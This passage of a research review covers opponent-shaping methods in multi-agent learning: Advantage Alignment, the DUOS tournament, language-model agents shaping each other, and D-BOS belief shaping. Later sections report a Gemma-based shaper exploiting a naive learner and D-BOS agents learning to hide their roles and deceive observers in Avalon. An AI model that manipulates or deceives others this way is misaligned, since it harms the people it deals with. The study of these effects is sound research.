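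In the main experiment, behaviour therefore settles on cooperation, and the outcome is fair, since the two learning agents earn about the same. It is less clear whether this outcome is an equilibrium. Weis and colleagues prove that predictive equilibria exist, but not that training reaches one. These equilibria correspond to subjective embedded equilibria if the agents' models are perfect. Cooperation in every round can't be a Nash equilibrium in a game of exactly 100 rounds, because either player gains a point by defecting in the last round. Against a reciprocating partner, this gain averages only 0.01 points per round, so the agents could still be at an approximate equilibrium. The experiment did not measure how much a newly trained opponent could gain.

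### Shaping through estimated values

Another family of methods, which includes LOQA, avoids both second derivatives and training over whole learning runs. LOQA assumes that an opponent is more likely to choose an action when its estimated value to the opponent is higher. An agent can then shape the opponent by changing those values, for instance by reciprocating cooperation so that cooperating becomes worth more.

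Advantage Alignment reduces this idea to a small change in the usual policy gradient. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the player's average in that situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified advantage of agent i at time t as

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

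where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket measures how well things have gone for agent i so far. If it is positive, the rule favours actions that help the others, and if it is negative, actions that hurt them.

The effect is much like tit-for-tat. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.96, and cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 2. If the previous round went 1 point better than expected for the agent, the modified advantage of cooperating is −1 + 0.92 × 2 = 0.84, and the agent learns to cooperate in that situation. If the round went 1 point worse than expected, the modified advantage is −1 − 0.92 × 2 = −2.84, and the agent learns not to cooperate.

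Duque and colleagues also explain why the rule favours cooperation early in training. While agents are improving, their estimates of their own returns lag behind, so their actual returns tend to exceed the estimates. This makes the bracket positive on average, and every agent gives weight to the others' gains. At the right strength, this is the same as maximising everyone's total reward. The bias fades as the estimates catch up. Part of the method's success therefore comes from errors in the value estimates, which favour cooperation when agents would otherwise settle on defection.

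Researchers applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors choose among the companies. At the original settings, self-interest and the common interest hardly differed, so the researchers made spending 70 times as effective at reducing climate risk. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then ended with more total wealth than agents trained by a standard method, even when the standard agents received rewards for climate-friendly investment. The Advantage Alignment agents also spread investment more evenly across companies.

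All the companies shared one network and all the investors another, so no outsider shaped any agent's learning in this test. Total wealth and inequality also do not show whether a single company could gain by deviating. Duque and colleagues write that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, unlike LOLA in the tandem game. This means that agents at an equilibrium would stay there, but it does not show that they would reach one.

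### A tournament of shapers

Lee and colleagues compared many of these methods directly, along with their own, DUOS. DUOS learns an agent's learning rule, which most researchers write by hand. After every match of 20 rounds, a network uses the agent's own record of the match to set how much to raise or lower the chance of cooperating in each of the five situations that a memory-one strategy distinguishes. They trained the network to earn as much as possible over lifetimes of 100 matches, against naive learners, fixed strategies, copies of itself and opponents trained to exploit it.

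In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0. DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

To check that shaping caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the same learners against DUOS's final strategy, held fixed from the first match. By the end, the learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final strategy on its own gives a learner little reason to cooperate, so the learner's behaviour must depend on how DUOS changed along the way.

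The naive learner had the better opponent model in this contest because it had access to DUOS's exact strategy after every match, while DUOS observed only the play itself. But the learner treated that strategy as fixed, and knowing it precisely did not help. Over its lifetime, the learner averaged a payoff of 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

The table gives results from the IPD tournament, in which every pair played 50 matches per lifetime. LOLA and its successor POLA had to infer their opponents' strategies from their actions. COALA-PG is a reconstruction because its code was not released.

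| Method | Reward against the naive learner | Naive learner's reward | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.54 |

LOLA came second of nine, ahead of methods that plan over entire learning runs. It was also by far the fairest of the strong entrants. LOLA and the naive learner both earned close to the 3 points that mutual cooperation yields, and the learner scored higher against LOLA than against any other opponent. LOLA ranked lower in other games, finishing sixth of seven in matching pennies and fourth of seven in both Chicken and Stag Hunt.

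DUOS won the tournament despite losing six of its eight pairings, because the score counts points earned, not margins of victory. It still leads when the naive learner is excluded, with an average of 1.93 against 1.83 for LOLA, so its success does not come only from exploiting that opponent. But these averages are far below 3. Most pairs of different shapers failed to cooperate, and M-FOS and SHAPER earned only about 1.4 each against each other.

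Copies of DUOS did much better together, converging to a fair outcome. Both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end, and copies from separate training runs did similarly well. However, when DUOS met a copy of itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two rewards. That objective is sensible for a rule that will be widely copied, but it gives the two copies a common interest. Their cooperation is therefore weaker evidence for the extortion mechanism than cooperation between agents that each maximise their own reward would be.

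M-FOS provides a cleaner comparison. The tournament version, trained only against naive learners, had almost the lowest score of all entrants when it played copies of itself. Pairs that trained first against naive learners and then with each other, with each agent rewarded only for its own results, scored 2.99 per round, almost exactly the value of mutual cooperation. This fits the calculation above, in which fixed extorters defect against each other and cooperate only if they keep learning together.

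Lee and colleagues also trained new opponents to exploit the finished DUOS rule, which is closer to a test of equilibrium than measuring average reward. In the IPD, these opponents earned only 0.08 per round more than tit-for-tat did against DUOS, so departing from simple reciprocity gained them little. In matching pennies, where an equilibrium player would lose nothing on average, they won 0.14 per round. DUOS was therefore still some way from equilibrium in this game, although training against exploiters had reduced its loss from 0.38 per round.

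### Crashes in Chicken

The tournament's version of Chicken pays 3 each if both drivers swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned that naive learners give way, and earned about 3.9 per round against them by going straight. Against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26, so they crashed almost every time. LOLA and DUOS also crashed in most rounds against these two.

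A crash is not an equilibrium of Chicken, since either driver would gain a point by swerving. The naive learner swerved, earned 0.98 against both M-FOS and SHAPER, and finished second in the tournament, while M-FOS finished last. The shaping strategies themselves cause this failure to reach equilibrium, unlike the cycles in Letcher's games, in which naive learners also get stuck.

DUOS played Chicken with the rule it had learned in the IPD. A version trained on Chicken yielded to M-FOS. Yielding raised DUOS's reward in that pairing from 0.11 to 0.98 and M-FOS's to almost 3.9, but a newly trained exploiter could then gain 0.89 per round from DUOS, up from 0.02. An agent that refuses to yield is hard to exploit but crashes when its opponent also refuses, and yielding to avoid the crash makes it easier to exploit.

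### Results that did not reproduce

Lee and colleagues checked each method against its published results before admitting it to the tournament, and excluded two that failed, LOQA and Advantage Alignment. LOQA learned the published behaviour in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but this may be due to Lee and colleagues' implementation, which they had to write themselves because no code for the IPD had been released.

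A third failure, which matters more for explaining cooperation, is that the reconstruction of COALA-PG did not reproduce the original's training in a mixed population, although it learned to shape naive learners even faster than the original. Weis and colleagues' experiments are therefore the stronger evidence that a mixed population leads to cooperation, but their agents use a different method.

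### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested in 2025 whether language models can shape each other's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each gave its move as a single token. The naive learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and it also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

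| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first and then cut its cooperation sharply. It held a steady level for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it. The learner ended up scoring far less than the 1 point a player gets from mutual defection, so the shaper was exploiting a learner that had not yet adapted, and the result was not an equilibrium. The same is true of matching pennies, where a player can avoid losing on average by tossing a fair coin.

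In Chicken and Stag Hunt, the learners did end at equilibria. In Chicken, pairs of naive learners settled on either of the two equilibria in which one driver swerves, while the shaper always obtained the one it preferred. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, while the shaper led its partner to the better one, where both earned the same reward. The shaper maximised its own reward in both games, so whether shaping was fair depended on the game.

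The study also reports cooperation in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. The shaper received 5.88 and the learner 2.86. This shows that such a shaper can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but leaves open whether a selfish shaper would. Every experiment paired one shaper with one naive learner, so the study does not test whether two language-model shapers would cooperate or crash.

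### Shaping beliefs

An agent can also influence others who are not updating their policies, by changing what they believe. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* applies this to games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. The method, D-BOS, assumes that observers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about an agent's role after each of its actions. It predicts these beliefs a few steps ahead, estimates their value to the agent, and adjusts the agent's policy to make them more favourable. The objective does not explicitly reward deception, but the agent may hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies if both help it win.

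In Avalon, agents trained by a standard method won 34% of games, agents with an explicit reward for deception won 24%, and D-BOS won 56% when it modelled each observer's point of view separately. In Rescue-the-General, a visually complex game with six players, the win rate rose from 10% to about 20%, with a wide margin of error, when D-BOS looked three steps ahead, and fell to 7% when it looked five steps ahead. Errors in the belief model build up with each step, so a longer forecast can be worse than a shorter one.

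These win rates are against opponents that trained alongside the agent, and they do not show whether play converged to an equilibrium. The study did not compare D-BOS with LOLA or M-FOS. Fairness also means something different here because the spies can win only if the loyal players lose, so the two sides have no cooperative outcome to share. Under the rules of the game, an observer whom the agent deceives is worse off.
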